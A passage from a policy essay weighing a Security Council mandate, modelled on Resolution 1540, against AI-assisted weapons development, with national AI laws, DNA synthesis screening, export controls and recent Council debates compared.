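A better yardstick is probably the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models, which is roughly four to eight months. If a government proposed a Council mandate on the day a closed model first reached a dangerous level, and the mandate moved at the pace of Resolution 1540, it would bind states at about the time anyone could download a comparable model. Most national laws would come years later. A government that wanted to prevent the download would need the legal power to do so before the Council voted.

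### Which countries would have to act

The companies that build the most capable models are mostly in the United States (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and China (including Alibaba and the developer of Kimi). Laws in those two countries could require most leading developers to test whether their models can help with weapons, protect the weights from theft, and withhold weights that would be dangerous to publish. The European Union and other large markets can also set conditions for foreign companies that sell there.

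UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that the countries with the most AI capability bear the most responsibility, according to Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). He is right about rules for developers, because a law on frontier models would have little to regulate in a country with no frontier developer.

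This greatly reduces the advantage of a Council mandate, because the United States and China each have a veto. The Council cannot bind either country to a rule that country rejects, and if both wanted the rule, each could pass it without the Council. A mandate might still reassure each government that the other had accepted the same duty. It would also bind countries to which a developer might move, although moving data centres and expert staff is much harder than rerouting a shipment of gyrocompasses.

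Once a model's weights are public, the laws of more countries matter. A group that has downloaded a large model can rent computers to run it, perhaps from a company abroad. Requiring such companies to check what their customers do would be of limited use if a neighbouring country had no such requirement.

The list of countries is longest for physical controls. Someone with a good plan from an AI model still has to obtain an organism or chemicals, equipment and somewhere to work, and may be able to do so in any country that doesn't check. The record under Resolution 1540 is also weakest on controls over materials, especially biological ones.

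DNA synthesis is a newer gap. A researcher can send the sequence of a gene to a company and receive the DNA by post. Many large suppliers voluntarily compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but a buyer can look for a supplier that does neither. Some laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines.

Resolution 1540 does not mention DNA synthesis, but its definition of related materials may cover part of it. The definition includes items listed by export control groups. One such group, the Australia Group, lists the genetic material of certain dangerous organisms and some DNA-making machines. A government could therefore treat controls on these items as part of its existing duty under the resolution. The definition does not specify whether governments must require every supplier to screen every order, including domestic ones.

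A rule that binds every state would be most useful for these physical controls, because a buyer can choose among many countries. But the controls require inspectors, registers and laboratory expertise, which many governments still lacked long after Resolution 1540 bound them in 2004.

### How long willing legislatures take

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have passed rules for AI developers without an order from the Council. They had staff and expert advice, and some had the companies on their own territory. Most still left a long gap between adopting a law and applying or enforcing it.

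| Law | Adopted | Date of effect | Months between | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2026 | 26 | 6.4 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 | 3 |
| California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 | 0.8 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models, the broad category that includes chatbots, until August 2026, more than five years later. The first draft had no such rules. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations as these models came into wide use. The rules took effect in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

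New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor signed it only in December, after negotiating changes. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, but only from 2028.

California's law took effect three months after the governor signed it, but the whole process took almost two years. It began with the introduction of a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

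Some of this delay is deliberate, because a new regulator needs time to hire people and companies need time to learn what the rules mean. A Council mandate would not remove those needs. It might get other governments to start sooner, but they would have fewer experts than the EU or California.

Developers acted faster than any of these legislatures. Anthropic put stronger biological safeguards on its models in May 2025 and OpenAI did the same in July, before the duties in any of these laws applied. But a company can drop a voluntary safeguard just as quickly, and its competitors need not adopt it, so speed alone does not make voluntary measures a substitute for law.

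### What Resolution 1540 already covers

The bans that Resolution 1540 requires apply regardless of how a weapon is made. In a country that has passed them, a person who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same offence as one who learned from a textbook.

So a new Council ban on using AI to make these weapons would mostly repeat an existing one. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also asked for common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. These would add more, because Resolution 1540 does not clearly require any of them.

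The existing ban covers accomplices, but it would rarely apply to a developer. Criminal law usually treats people as accomplices only if they knew about the crime or meant to help. A company that releases a general-purpose model normally doesn't know about any particular plot, even if it has been careless about safeguards.

Punzi wants the Council to widen Resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for carrying out the new provisions. She points out that resolutions in 2016 and 2022 already expressed concern about non-state actors exploiting rapid advances in science and technology. An autonomous system specially designed to carry one of these weapons could already count as a means of delivery.

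Her main legal argument is that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses seem to fall outside the resolution, because its provisions refer to weapons purposes. This reading is too narrow, because the definition of related materials covers listed technology that "could be used" to design or produce the weapons, which includes a great deal of ordinary industrial equipment. AI models fall outside that definition because they are not on the lists.

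In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to its export control list. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule did not cover models with published weights, so it would not have restricted copies that anyone could download. Still, it suggests that a government can bring AI models under export controls without waiting for a new Council resolution.

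Punzi also discusses generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction itself, because people can use it to spread propaganda and disinformation. A mandate that covered those uses would probably take much longer to negotiate, because governments disagree far more about what counts as harmful speech than about whether private groups should have nerve agents.

Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, proposes either amending Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She argues that people can copy and transfer AI models at little cost, unlike nuclear material. But she writes about AI-enabled weapons such as autonomous drones, and expressly leaves aside AI help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Her case for reform therefore lends little direct support to a mandate against the misuse considered here.

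At least one government, Morocco, has raised a similar idea. In the Council's September 2025 debate, it suggested considering an approach like that of Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors and terrorist groups. The suggestion appears in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work.

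### Rules that outlast the models

Defenders of a mandate can reply that a well-written duty doesn't need revising as AI changes. For example, the drafters of Resolution 1540 did not have chatbots in mind in 2004, yet its bans still apply when someone uses a chatbot to break them.

The same approach can work in national law. Malaysia applied the catch-all clause of its 2010 statute to AI chips. If the statute had listed particular chips instead, the legislature would have had to amend it.

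The drawback of general wording is that officials still have to decide what it means in practice. The EU tried to combine a general duty with an adjustable threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new act of parliament. The 1540 Committee has no comparable power to update a binding technical standard for all UN members.

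Even physical controls need some updating. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign the genes of known toxins so that some of the software used to screen DNA orders missed them. The software's makers issued a fix that caught most of the redesigned genes. A law that required suppliers to screen with current methods would not have needed amending after this discovery, unlike one that required them to use a fixed list of sequences.

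The reply is strongest for duties such as registering laboratories, checking customers and licensing exports of dangerous materials. It is weaker for rules about which models a developer may release, since those rules have to refer in some way to what a model can do. A mandate could let national regulators judge that, but it would then depend on each country having a competent regulator.

### The case for adopting a mandate early

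A law that comes too late for today's models may still be in time for later ones. Security Council Report warns that a technology's risks may become fully visible only once it is in wide use and harder to contain.

If a government proposed a mandate in January 2027 and everything then went as it did with Resolution 1540, the Council would adopt it in August 2027. A country as quick as Pakistan would have a law in January 2028. About half of all UN members would have the main criminal bans by the middle of 2031, though many members had a head start in 2004 from older laws. Controls on materials would take much longer.

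Anthropic judged in November 2026 that its newest models could not yet replace the rare experts who might develop a new kind of weapon. If a model reaches that level in 2028, only a few governments would have acted on a Council mandate on AI misuse, compared with perhaps half if it takes until 2032. Nobody can reliably predict when this will happen, so the value of starting early is uncertain, but it shrinks each year the Council waits.

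The mandate could take effect faster than Resolution 1540 did if it shared some features of the quicker mandates, such as duties that governments can carry out by order. The Council could also attach a model law for drafters to copy. Neither change would provide the inspectors that laboratory controls need.

But governments can get much of the early start without a new mandate. Every UN member already has a duty to secure dangerous biological and chemical materials, so governments can begin on the missing controls today. I think that is a better use of the next year or two than negotiating a new mandate, which would take months and might give some governments a reason to wait.

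A new mandate would add the most where the existing duty is unclear or absent, especially on screening DNA orders and on companies that rent out computing power. Both require action in many countries, and the Council could address them without describing the latest AI model.

### The Council's record on AI

The Council first discussed AI in a formal meeting in July 2023, at Britain's initiative. In the 40 months since then, nearly six times as long as the whole negotiation of Resolution 1540, no draft of a binding resolution on AI has become public. A draft could still exist, since the permanent members kept early drafts of Resolution 1540 to themselves in 2003.

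Law is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Article 39 gives the Council wide freedom to decide what counts as a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Council applied that term to the Ebola outbreak in Africa. It could apply it to AI-assisted weapons-making if enough members agreed.

By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text devoted to technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and create no duty to pass laws. Even so, Security Council Report found that members had removed most of the practical steps from the draft, including a request for the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports. They also removed a reference to the need to anticipate such advances.

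Morocco made its suggestion at the first open debate on AI, which South Korea convened in September 2025. Russia questioned whether the Council should take up AI as a broad subject at all. Brazil had warned in 2023 against treating AI too much as a security matter. These arguments resemble those made in 2004, and in a debate on cyber threats Egypt said that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body".

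On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center notes that the statement takes no direct position on how to govern AI, and sees this as a way to keep the subject open without a fight over the Council's role. Four members are too few to supply the nine votes a resolution needs.

The Council heard a much more urgent message on 23 September 2026, when Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a meeting that France convened. France wanted common rules under the UN, and China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

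Russia argued at the same meeting that states should decide on AI controls at national level and that any dialogue should rest on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). National control could be compatible with a resolution like 1540, which leaves the details of each law to governments. Russia's insistence on consensus is a bigger problem for speed because it would let any participant delay the process.

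The American position matters most for timing. The United States proposed Resolution 1540 in 2003 and pushed it through, but it now opposes global rules on AI and can veto a Council mandate. The seven-month period has therefore not begun. It could begin soon if the United States changed its position, perhaps because of an attack. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a mandate adopted in response to an attack would come too late to prevent that attack, and most national laws would follow well after the mandate.

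Two governments may reach a narrower agreement sooner. The United States and China have discussed a system to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. They could set it up largely through existing officials, without new criminal laws or the consent of 191 other countries, but it would not control a laboratory in a third country.

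The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in a debate convened by Latvia. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of testing for risk, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also wanted governments to urgently start negotiating a binding agreement, but on lethal autonomous weapons. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) quotes India's ambassador calling misuse of new technologies by terrorists and other non-state actors a "grave concern", but much of the debate was about warfare, disinformation and peacekeeping.

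The General Assembly is not obviously a quicker route. A day later, one of its committees approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the participating delegations voted for it, and the United States and the European Union objected. The draft concerned the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states to pass laws.

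Governments could instead try to address AI through the 1540 Committee and its next comprehensive review. The Committee could encourage states to screen DNA orders or consider AI when they update their control lists, without asking the Council for a new duty. But the Committee works by consensus, so getting its agreement can be harder than passing a Council resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto. The dispute with Russia over experts' work on synthetic pathogens suggests that proposals on AI would meet the same resistance in the Committee.
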